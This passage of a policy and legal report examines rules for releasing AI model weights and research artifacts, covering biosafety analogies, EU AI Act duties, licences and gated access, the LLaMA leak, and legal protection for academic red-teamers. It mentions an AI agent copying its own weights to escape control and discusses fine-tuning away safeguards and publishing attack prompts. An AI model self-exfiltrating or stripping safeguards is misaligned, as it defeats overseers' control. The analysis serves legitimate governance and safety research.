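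The replacement policy took more than a year. *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent body must review projects that could turn into such research before an agency may fund them. The policy drops the earlier lists of pathogens, and research with any biological agent is now judged by its likely outcome. Institutions that receive federal money for life-science research must also check their privately funded projects and report risky ones, but the ban does not cover private funding. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects to the policy because it thinks the categories are so broad that the policy will hamper preparation for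 outbreaks.

The new policy has formally replaced the 2024 policy and its predecessors, but much of its operation depends on guidance from the funding agencies. One passage sets a 120-day deadline for that guidance, which passed on November 17, and another sets a 180-day deadline, which falls in mid-January. As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have issued it. The suspension under the 2025 order continues until the guidance and review bodies are in place.

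The new policy's language on publication is mild. Journals "could consider" stricter review for manuscripts on potentially dangerous work, and *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal health preparedness agency (ASPR), states that the policy is not meant to impede publishing basic or applied research. The grant conditions may be more restrictive. A project's approved plan for reducing risk can include limits on sharing information, and an institution that breaks the conditions can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. A laboratory that accepts such limits should also check whether its results still count as fundamental research under the export rules, which the policy does not change.

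For AI research, the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify a biological agent in a laboratory. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers use software to design new agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. A group could therefore train a model to design viruses and post its weights without breaching the ban. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a new oversight body will review the use of AI in the field, but the policy itself only requires the White House science office to convene a group that will "monitor advancements".

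### Testing the comparison with weights

Biosafety rules rest on several facts about organisms and the places that hold them, and only some are true of weights.

Weights are easier to copy than organisms. Someone who receives a microbe has to keep it alive and grow it, and its descendants may mutate, whereas a copied weights file is identical to the original. Llama 3.1 405B fills about 810 gigabytes at its original precision of two bytes per weight, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 108 minutes. A single careless recipient can therefore end a model's containment for everyone, and faster than with most organisms.

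Inspecting the recipients of a released language model is also harder than inspecting a high-containment laboratory. The laboratory is a specialised building, and its owner notifies the authorities before work starts. People can run a small model on a laptop at home without inspectors knowing. The largest models still need data-centre equipment, so inspecting their recipients is more realistic, at least while only a few organisations hold the weights.

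Weights cannot be recalled once they have been downloaded, and the same is often true of released organisms. The release directive's preamble warns that the effects of a release may be irreversible and calls for ways to retrieve modified organisms in an emergency, which suggests that lawmakers did not think they already had such methods. Researchers can usually end a field trial of maize by destroying the plants, but downloaded weights are more like engineered bacteria in open soil, because nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

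The biggest difference between model weights and a virus is that weights do not spread by themselves. A model file does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware, which is expensive for the largest models. After a leak, governments and companies can intervene in ways that biologists cannot, for example by having hosting sites remove the file or cloud providers refuse to run it. These controls get weaker as hardware becomes cheaper and small models become more capable. They would also be much less reliable against an agent that could copy its own weights to other computers and obtain the means to run them.

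Harm from weights also depends more on people. An escaped pathogen is dangerous whatever anyone intends, while most misuse of an open model requires a user who wants to do harm or is careless about the result. Weights resemble the methods in the H5N1 papers in this respect, but using those methods would have required a virology laboratory and years of training. A model's user needs much less skill because the model supplies some of it. Weights therefore fall somewhere between an organism and a publication, and neither the release directive nor the treatment of scientific papers fits them well.

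Biologists have long experience of sorting organisms by risk, but testers find it harder to establish what a model can do because the answer changes with the prompt, the tools it can use and any later fine-tuning. The contained-use directive deals with uncertainty by requiring laboratories to review their classifications and tighten their barriers if a risk proves higher than expected. A developer can do the same with weights on its own servers but not with weights it has released.

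On balance, the comparison with biosafety supports rules for containing dangerous model weights and for deciding when to release them. It offers little help with models that are already public.

### Rules that carry over

The most useful biosafety rule to borrow is the condition on the recipient. Lawmakers could say that supplying a model to another laboratory is not market placement if the laboratory uses it only for research in a secure environment. A group with fifty vetted partners would then have an exemption that fits its situation. For the rule to work as it does in biology, the recipient would need legal duties of its own, such as registering, controlling access and reporting leaks. A promise to the sender is much weaker, since a university is unlikely to sue a colleague who breaks it. The security conditions in America's withdrawn rule on chips and weights show that officials can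 write such requirements in detail.

Few universities have secure computing facilities, so this would concentrate research on restricted models in rich institutions, where work on the most dangerous pathogens is already concentrated. The four-class system reduces the problem in biology by leaving harmless work almost unrestricted, and an AI version would need something similar. Most academic models would belong in the lowest class, where containment would be pointless.

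Part B could serve as a model for a middle category of research releases. The AI Act has little between a laboratory test and market placement. Its rules on real-world testing come closest, but they were written for trials of high-risk systems, not for sharing a model so that others can study it. Under a middle category, a group might run a monitored demo for three months and then give the weights to registered laboratories, moving to each new stage only if the results of the last were reassuring. OpenAI voluntarily followed a similar sequence when it released GPT-2 in stages.

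Open weights would not fit in that category. A field trial is limited in place and time, and the authority can stop it, but no one can limit a public download in these ways. Posting the weights is closer to the final step under Part C and would need the most evidence.

Researchers would reasonably object to waiting 90 days for permission in a field where papers become outdated within months. The delay is hard to justify for ordinary models, and authorities could not process an application for every upload. The European Union's release directive allows simpler procedures for organisms with which authorities have enough experience, and lawmakers could likewise require advance consent only for models with unusual capabilities. They should not require consent for papers. The directive regulates releases of organisms, and a biologist needs no consent under it to publish an article about one.

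The select-agent rule on restored virulence could improve how fine-tuning is regulated. The European Commission's one-third rule is based on how much computation a modification used, but removing a model's refusals takes very little. The select-agent rule depends only on whether the danger has returned, however much work the change took. According to the Commission's summary, European food safety experts similarly concluded that the hazards of engineered microbes depend on the changes made, "regardless of the method used".

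If the rule applied to AI, a regulator could exempt a model from certain duties when tests showed that its safeguards held. Anyone who removed the safeguards and passed the model on would have those duties for the new version, while the original developer would not. A university could still strip the safeguards from a copy for an experiment under containment, but it could not post the result as if it were the exempt model.

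A rule that doesn't require intent could catch people who only wanted a better translator, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. It would be fairer to apply the rule when someone releases the modified model and knew, or could have found out with a simple test, that the safeguards were gone. Refusals that people can easily remove are also a poor basis for exempting open weights. Officials exclude a weakened strain because they judge it safe, and they would have reason to hesitate over one that an amateur could restore in an afternoon. There would be a better case for exempting a model whose developers kept the hazardous material out of its training data, because restoring the danger would mean finding that material and training the model on it.

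### Rules that do not

Other parts of biosafety law would work badly for models. Under Part C, a company must submit a new notification before using an organism for a purpose outside the original one. Requiring separate consent for each purpose would be unworkable for general-purpose models, which people value because they can find new uses for them. The release directive also covers every modified organism unless an exemption applies, since even a harmless-looking one may reproduce. Small models such as spam filters cannot reproduce, so treating every free download of one as a regulated release would burden thousands of researchers for almost no benefit.

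Only some of the duties that follow an unauthorised release would transfer to model weights. Member states must end such a release, start remedial action if necessary and inform the public. A government could order the developer to take the weights down and could warn the public about the risks, but it could not end the release. Developers and regulators would have to focus most of their effort on the period before the first download, when containment still works.

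## Research-only licences, gated access and disclaimers

Researchers who want to publish weights but limit their use to research often write "for research purposes only" in the model's description, choose a licence that forbids other uses, or make people accept terms before downloading. These measures cost almost nothing and need no regulator's approval. Some of them can reduce the researchers' own legal duties, but they do much less to limit what other people do with the model.

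### Intended purpose and Article 25

A label has the most effect under the AI Act's high-risk rules, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the definition, which covers the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider chooses that purpose, but authorities can look for evidence of it in the instructions, the technical documentation, any promotional statements and anything else the provider has published about the system.

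Suppose a group posts a demo that scores CVs. On the demo's page, the group explains that it built the demo to measure whether language models penalise employment gaps, and that nobody should use the scores to choose staff. The group can then argue that it did not intend the demo for recruitment. That argument would be much weaker if the group also promised employers on the page that the tool would halve the time they spend hiring.

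If a company uses the demo for hiring anyway, it may become the provider itself. Under *Article 25* of the Act, as amended in July 2026, this happens when someone:

- puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

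The original maker then stops being the provider of that system. It normally still has to help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the maker made clear from the start that the system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A university could therefore avoid this work with one sentence on its demo's page. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls for clearer limits on these duties, because they can apply to organisations that do nothing high-risk themselves.

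Article 25 applies to systems already on the market or in service, and a university may have argued that its upload was neither. That argument would free the university from a provider's duties, but it would make it harder to say that Article 25 passed those duties to the company. The company would probably be the provider anyway if it had built its own system around the university's model, but if it used the demo unchanged, it might be unclear who the provider was.

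A stated purpose also gives little protection against the Act's prohibitions. The July 2026 ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images covers foreseeable as well as intended output. The recitals to the EU amendment list usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, but under them safeguards should demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Makers should also take into account users who bypass the safeguards without significant technical changes. A licence term alone is very unlikely to meet that standard.

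### Labels that researchers could use

Wernick and Meding suggest two ways for researchers to lower their risk under the AI Act, besides publishing only a model. Researchers can state that the release is for scientific research, perhaps labelling it a "pre-compliant research publication". They can also use a licence to limit what recipients may do with it.

Wernick and Meding concede that these options also offer limited legal certainty. Providers must take reasonably foreseeable misuse into account, so a research label does not help when a release poses obvious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It is uncertain how far a disclaimer, contract or licence can limit a researcher's liability. They want the Commission to confirm whether terms that restrict an artifact to scientific use are valid.

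The research label is probably the most useful of these for a system like the CV demo, because the high-risk classification and Article 25 both depend on purpose. It is less useful for bringing a release within the research exemptions. A label is some evidence that science was a system's sole purpose under Article 2(6), but it does not remove a company's option to sell the result. It also does not settle whether the supply was commercial, because a company that gives away a research-only model to attract customers is still acting in a business context.

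### The trap for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model on the EU market brings duties for its provider, whatever its intended purpose and however it is labelled. A research-only licence can even add to these duties, because it disqualifies the model from the Act's open-source exceptions. Wernick and Meding point this out, and the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, confirm it.

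Suppose a university has placed a general-purpose model without systemic risk on the market. An ordinary open-source licence could exempt it from the documentation duties. If the university limits the licence to research as a precaution, it loses that exemption and must prepare information for companies that build on the model, even though the licence bars most of them from using it.

Under the guidelines, a licence can still count as open-source if it restricts uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups. A ban on using the model to design pathogens would probably qualify. Developers may also verify users for safety reasons if they do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A group that rejected applicants from certain countries because of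 export rules could therefore put its open-source status at risk.

Access gates also collect personal data, which the Commission treats like charging money unless the data serve only the model's security and bring no commercial or financial gain. A group that collects email addresses to trace misuse should keep the exception, but one that also uses them to advertise its spin-off's services would lose it.

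Excluding the EU market has a clearer legal effect than labelling a model as research. If a developer gives a model to a company outside the EU and unequivocally rules out its use on the EU market, the company becomes the provider if it later brings the model to that market as part of its own system. This does not help a European university that wants others in the EU to use its model.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a release that avoids research-only terms. The developers published the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and made all the training data available. People who download the models from Hugging Face must first accept an acceptable-use policy, and the gate records their acceptance. The developers also published a training summary and a document on transparency and copyright for the EU rules, but they do not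 claim that any of this is legally sufficient. The gate does not reach everyone who gets the weights, because Apache 2.0 lets recipients pass them on to people who have never seen the policy.

### LLaMA and GPT-4chan

Meta's release of LLaMA shows what happens when recipients ignore the terms of access. On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta decided case by case which researchers could have the weights. A week later, someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan. The link led to a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of files to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights stayed in circulation.

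Although anonymous users were ignoring LLaMA's licence, a university with a reputation to protect still followed it. In mid-March, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples for less than $600. They restricted it to academic research, partly because LLaMA's licence required that. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

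No research-only licence applied to GPT-4chan. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. Kilcher then used bots running the model to post about 15,000 messages in a day on the same board, whose users did not know they were part of an experiment. Kilcher also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face. The company disabled downloads within days, in June, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times.

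In Meta's case, one recipient was enough to give everyone access despite the gate. In Kilcher's case, Hugging Face acted faster than a court could have, but it could only stop new downloads from its own site. It had no control over the bots, which posted on another website, and calling the project an experiment did not protect the people on that forum.

### How gates and licences work in practice

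According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, a model has no gate unless its author adds one, and the author decides how strict it is. The default gate approves every request automatically once the user has shared personal information with the author, so nobody has to check whether the user is a researcher. An author can switch to manual approval and decide each request individually. Access always goes to individual users, so a university cannot obtain it once for all its staff.

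Hugging Face explains that authors can block a user's future downloads even after approving that user's access, and can download a report of who has access. An author could use the report to warn users about a fault or investigate a leak, but it would not show who was responsible if hundreds of people had received identical files.

No published study appears to have measured how often gated weights leak, or how many applicants give false details. LLaMA shows that a gate can fail quickly, but demand for that model was unusually high. A gated model that classifies bird calls may never leak because few people want it. This lack of data is a good reason not to give gated releases a general legal exemption yet. For the most capable models, Özcan and colleagues recommend verified-access programmes that let only credentialed researchers download the weights. These programmes would exclude casual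 misusers better than an automatic gate, but they would still depend on every approved researcher keeping the file secure.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, the project's more permissive licence dropped restrictions in the model's licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) looked at licences written for machine learning, some of which prohibit uses such as surveillance. Only 4.2% of the applications built on models with machine-learning licences kept a licence of that type.

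These figures do not show how often people break the rules on use. A programmer may put a permissive licence on a harmless app without reading the model's terms, and never do anything those terms forbid. But the next person to reuse the app may not learn about the restrictions. Many models have no stated terms. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found licences on almost 650,000 of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, or about 38%.

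Even clear terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A developer cannot see what happens on someone else's computer, and suing an anonymous or foreign user is rarely practical. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) therefore describes licences that restrict use as more useful for establishing norms than as binding contracts. Stanford's treatment of LLaMA fits this description.

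### Limiting what the model knows

A developer can also restrict the model itself by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. These models showed much less knowledge of such threats than a model trained on unfiltered text, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

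The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few dozen steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best existing method in the comparison.

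This is a considerable improvement, but the attacks were cheap. Using the usual estimate for training computation:

6 × 6.9 billion weights × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

An Nvidia H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could do that in under nine hours, for about $17 at $2 an hour. The result does not show that the models would resist someone with a larger budget. Such a person would also need a good collection of hazardous text, which may be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

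Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that appears in its prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. A search tool, for example, could supply such information. Filtering also suits specialised knowledge better than general behaviour. Developers can leave virology papers out of the training data, but removing everything a model could use to imitate an abusive forum would be much harder. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it does not help a university that fine-tunes someone else's model.

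The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes filtering as promising but calls the techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature. Filtering has a clear advantage over a licence or gate because it works without the recipient's cooperation. However, it does not bring a released model within the AI Act's research exemptions, which do not depend on the knowledge a model contains. If lawmakers made filtering a condition of a future exemption, an outside tester could check it by trying to restore the missing knowledge before the developer released the weights.

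### Liability for defective products

Even if a release does not breach the AI Act, someone harmed by it may seek compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Injured people must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if it is likely but excessively difficult to prove, for example because the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

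The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Information is not a product, so papers and most datasets fall outside the directive. It does not mention model weights, but they would probably count as software, or at least as a component, because they largely determine how the finished system behaves.

Only individuals can claim under this directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data they do not use professionally. A patient injured because a diagnostic tool missed a tumour could have a claim. A job applicant rejected by a biased CV-screening demo would not, because the directive does not cover discrimination by itself, though other laws might help.

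Contracts cannot exclude or limit liability to an injured person under the directive, so a clause refusing all liability for a skin-cancer model would have no effect on a patient's claim. Warnings do not make a defective product safe, but courts consider the instructions when they decide what safety people could expect, so labelling the model as research-only might affect whether it was defective.

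Most academic releases are better protected by the EU directive's exclusion for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the directive's recitals, posting such software on an open repository does not count as making it available on the market unless it is done commercially. Supply by non-profit organisations is normally non-commercial. If a company builds the software into a product, a person injured by that product can claim from the company but not from the software's non-commercial maker.

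A research-only licence weakens this protection too. The recitals describe free and open-source software as software that anyone can use, modify and redistribute, which a research-only licence does not allow. A university that chose one would have to rely on the general rule that manufacturers are not liable for products they never placed on the market or put into service. Placing a product on the market or putting it into service also requires commercial activity, so a purely academic group should still avoid liability, but it would have to prove that the rule applies.

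As under the AI Act guidelines, collecting personal data can make a free release commercial. The open-source exclusion does not apply if people obtain the software in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. An access gate that collects names and email addresses should therefore have a narrow, documented security purpose. A publicly funded supply can also be commercial. Under the recitals, products made for a publicly funded service have an economic character, so a university hospital that offers its own diagnostic tool to patients could be liable.

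Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer. A start-up that removes an open model's safeguards and sells the result would be responsible for defects it introduced. If the original developer was commercial, it could defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. That defence would be less convincing if the original was already defective because its safeguards were easy to remove. Courts cannot reduce a manufacturer's liability just because a third party's actions also contributed to the damage.

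The directive takes effect through national laws, and not every country will be ready. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), updated since publication, reports that only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs by August 2026, while eight other countries had published bills. Austria's justice ministry published its draft on October 23, but the government had not submitted a bill to parliament when Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) last reported on it. The directive leaves national negligence rules in place, so a university outside its scope could still face a negligence claim for releasing a model it knew to be dangerous.

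## What protects academic red-teamers, and whether it covers publication

The terms developers attach to their models also bind the people who test those models. An academic who red-teams a commercial chatbot gains access and probes it, usually reports the problems to the developer, and then publishes. The law treats these three acts differently. Most of the protection American researchers have won since 2022 covers the probing, and much less of it covers the prompts or weights they may publish afterwards.

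### Gaining access and probing

Commercial models run on the developer's servers, and users must accept terms of service that often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies can enforce these terms by closing accounts or taking legal action. Closing an account is quick and needs no court. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports that academics warned that the risk of losing an account may be enough to deter researchers who depend on it for other work.

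The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime law, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under it for good-faith security research. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. What they learn must be "used primarily to promote the security or safety" of that type of device or service, or of its users. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

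The policy fits a test of whether outsiders can steal a chatbot's stored conversations. It fits less well when a sociologist measures whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people with foreign names, because bias is not obviously a security flaw. Another part of the policy, which applies regardless of the work's purpose, may help the sociologist more. It says that breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge.

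The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and the department could change it without Congress. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* adds that the policy has no effect on civil liability, so a company can still sue under the CFAA.

Copyright law creates another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions, and one of them covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of such research, supported a further exemption that would have covered testing whether AI systems are trustworthy, including tests for bias, sexual content and copyright infringement.

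The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption, and the Librarian agreed in October 2024. The Register accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright. But the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, and an exemption from section 1201 would not stop a company from closing an account.

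The Register also doubted that the researchers were bypassing an access control in the legal sense. Someone who logs in with valid details has not bypassed the login, even if they later break the terms of service. Breaking into the login system would count as bypassing it. A cap on the number of requests does not control access to a work, because it only requires users to stop sending more.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes this reasoning because researchers can cite it if a company threatens to sue them under section 1201. The Office concluded that prompts that get past a model's safeguards do not by themselves break that law. Researchers who break encryption for AI tests unrelated to security probably still break it. The Office's view can persuade a court but does not bind it, and the National Telecommunications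 and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, partly disagreed. It thought certain prompts could fall under section 1201's ban and supported an exemption (Federal Register, 2024).

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), supporters of new exemptions must submit evidence by December 7, 2026 and opponents by February 22, 2027, with replies due a month later. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should continue until 2030. Petitions for new exemptions closed in August, so the Librarian can grant one for AI research in this cycle only if someone requested it by then.

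### Promises from developers

Because the companies control access, a promise from them can help researchers more than an exemption from section 1201. Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a company promises not to sue people whose good-faith research follows established practice for disclosing security flaws. The second is a technical safe harbor, in which it promises not to close their accounts. A company could implement the technical safe harbor by letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or by offering an independent appeal after a suspension.

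Their most important condition was that the company should not decide alone who is acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves at the time, which would leave a researcher who had embarrassed the company dependent on its goodwill.

Companies also reasonably worry that someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and that waiting for an outside verdict may leave a dangerous user online. A temporary suspension with a quick independent review would address most of this concern. Universities could also confirm research projects before they start, and an impostor would find that confirmation hard to fake.

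Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief on the 2024 study, describes company practices as "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome". Researchers had to either wait for access programmes that did not reply or risk losing their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) noted that Congress encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

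Company policies have followed much the same division. OpenAI did extend its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal. But IBM's policy (2025) closely follows the Justice Department's definition, so it covers security flaws but may not cover the sociologist's bias test.

HackerOne (2026), a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, published terms written specifically for AI research on January 20, 2026. An organisation that adopts them agrees to:

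- treat good-faith AI research as authorised;
- refrain from legal action;
- grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service;
- support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised research.

These terms go further than the Justice Department's policy because they also limit civil claims. But HackerOne's announcement contains no explicit promise to keep a researcher's account open, which was the point of the technical safe harbor. It lists Anthropic and several other large organisations as customers but does not state that any has adopted the AI terms.

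The terms apply only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Suppose a bank builds its customer-service chatbot on another company's model. The bank can authorise tests of the chatbot, but it cannot stop the model's developer from banning a researcher whose prompts trigger the developer's filters. Or the developer may welcome testing when the bank does not.

### Telling the developer

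A report to the developer can put the researcher at risk, because it may amount to a written admission of having broken the terms of service. The promises above matter most here, because they give the researcher some assurance that the developer will treat the report as a technical matter rather than a legal one. OpenAI, for example, invites hackers acting in good faith to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws.

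Reporting also strengthens a claim to good faith, since a researcher who tells the developer first looks much less like an extortionist. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the companion terms for ordinary security research, asks both sides to refer to common security practice if they disagree about good faith. That is better than letting the company decide, although AI research has fewer settled practices to consult.

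*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) addresses this stage by proposing a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way to pass each report to everyone it affects. The last proposal responds to a difference between AI and ordinary software. A flaw in a banking app usually concerns one bank, while a prompt that defeats one chatbot may work on several competitors' products. A researcher who reports it only to the first developer leaves the others exposed, but one who contacts them all may find that only some have promised not to sue.

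### Tests that can be crimes

No company can authorise a criminal offence. Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case because testing whether an image generator will produce it may create an illegal image. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that this risk made testing difficult under British law, even for organisations that fight abuse. The foundation, a charity that finds and removes this material, recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

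A memorandum from the UK Parliament on the government's proposed law explains that, without the tests, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed a defence for authorised testers. Ministers could designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). The government moved the defence as an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill, which already contained a narrower power to authorise tests of image generators made for producing abuse material. In a letter, the responsible minister extended the testing plans to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent (Hanson, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2025). The minister presented the amendments to the House of Lords on November 27 (Hansard,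 *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The defence protects nobody until ministers have made regulations and authorised particular testers. American rules on dangerous pathogens are similar, requiring laboratories to register before they hold a sample. This is sensible for material this harmful, but it offers little to an independent academic. In its announcement, the government mentioned developers and child-protection bodies, and a university group would need the same authorisation before it began testing.

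American researchers have less protection. One federal possession offence has a defence for people who hold fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. That may help someone who comes across an image by accident, but it does not suit a tester who deliberately tests whether a model produces such images and needs enough results to measure how often.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued for a federal safe harbor for these tests. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports the central recommendation that Congress let technology companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, Pfefferkorn returned to the subject in The New York Times. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming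 of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes the argument that current laws do not "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users, which deters companies from testing. Pfefferkorn also called for immediate congressional hearings in the article, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

An offender could use a broad safe harbor as an excuse for possessing illegal images. Requiring authorization in advance, as in Britain, would largely remove that risk. Lawmakers could also make authorization conditional on testers destroying images after use and protecting the staff who see them. A safe harbor limited to companies would leave out academics, who have less reason than companies to keep quiet about a bad result.

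Some research can avoid making illegal images. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises testers to imitate real misuse as far as the law allows. Researchers can also examine the training data. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the dataset in the Hamburg copyright case, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material, and a Canadian child-protection organisation confirmed the matches. The published report included the numbers but not the links, which went to child-protection organisations. LAION withdrew the dataset and later issued a cleaned version.

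### Which protections cover publication

Suppose a university group has tested a company's chatbot and wants to publish a paper with aggregate results, such as the share of prompts that produced harmful answers. The group also has a dataset of the attack prompts. In a separate experiment, it downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards.

| Protection | Aggregate results | Attack prompts | Weights with safeguards removed |
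|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Probably covers the testing behind them | May cover the testing, if the group uses the findings mainly to improve security | Of no use, because the group worked on its own copy |
| Copyright Office's 2024 reasoning | Supports the legality of the testing | Suggests that prompts are not bypassing tools | Does not address them |
| HackerOne's AI terms | Probably cover the testing, on an adopter's systems | At most, cover attacks on the adopter's systems | Do not cover them |
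| UK testing defence | Unnecessary for figures alone | Designed for testing, not publication | Designed for testing, not publication |

The paper is the safest of the three. In the US, the First Amendment protects it as speech, and aggregate figures give readers little help with attacks. In the studies the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed, researchers also added warnings, shortened or redacted harmful answers, and printed only selected examples. A company can still close the group's account despite these precautions, and auditors told the Office they feared suspension for releasing findings as well as for testing.

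It is less clear how the Justice Department's policy applies to a dataset of attack prompts. The policy concerns access to computers, and posting a file is not access. But publication could affect whether the earlier access qualifies, because the information it produced must be used mainly to promote security or safety. The policy is unclear on whether this means the researchers' own use or everyone's. Researchers who reported the flaw and waited for a fix have a good case under either reading. A group that posted working prompts while the flaw was still open would find it harder to show that security was the main use.

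The section 1201 exemption refused in 2024 would not have covered the dataset even if it had been granted. The Librarian can exempt people from the ban on bypassing an access control, but not from the separate ban on distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose. The Register's reasoning helps indirectly, because if a prompt does not bypass an access control, a collection of prompts is not a tool for doing so. If a court agreed with the telecommunications agency that certain prompts can fall under the ban on bypassing, the group's dataset could carry more legal risk than its experiment.

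Under a company safe harbor, the developer of one chatbot can agree to the release, but it cannot agree for competitors whose models respond to the same prompts. Those companies may not have promised a safe harbor, or may have good reason to object if nobody warned them.

None of these protections applies to the modified weights. The group changed the model on its own computer, without using anyone else's account or server, so it faced little risk under computer-crime law during the experiment. For the same reason, rules about good-faith access don't help it at release. Its legal position then depends on the original model's licence and on the rules for supplying models. If the weights came from a developer's early-access programme, the exception for evaluators in American state laws doesn't give the group a right to publish them.

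Illegal content is the exception to this order of risk, because some things are unlawful to share in any form. The UK bill makes it an offence to possess or supply image generators made for producing child sexual abuse material, and another offence covers guides to making such images. A researcher could therefore commit a crime by publishing such a generator's weights or detailed instructions, even without any images. The EU's July 2026 ban on such systems adds to the risk.

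### Releasing the artifacts or holding them back

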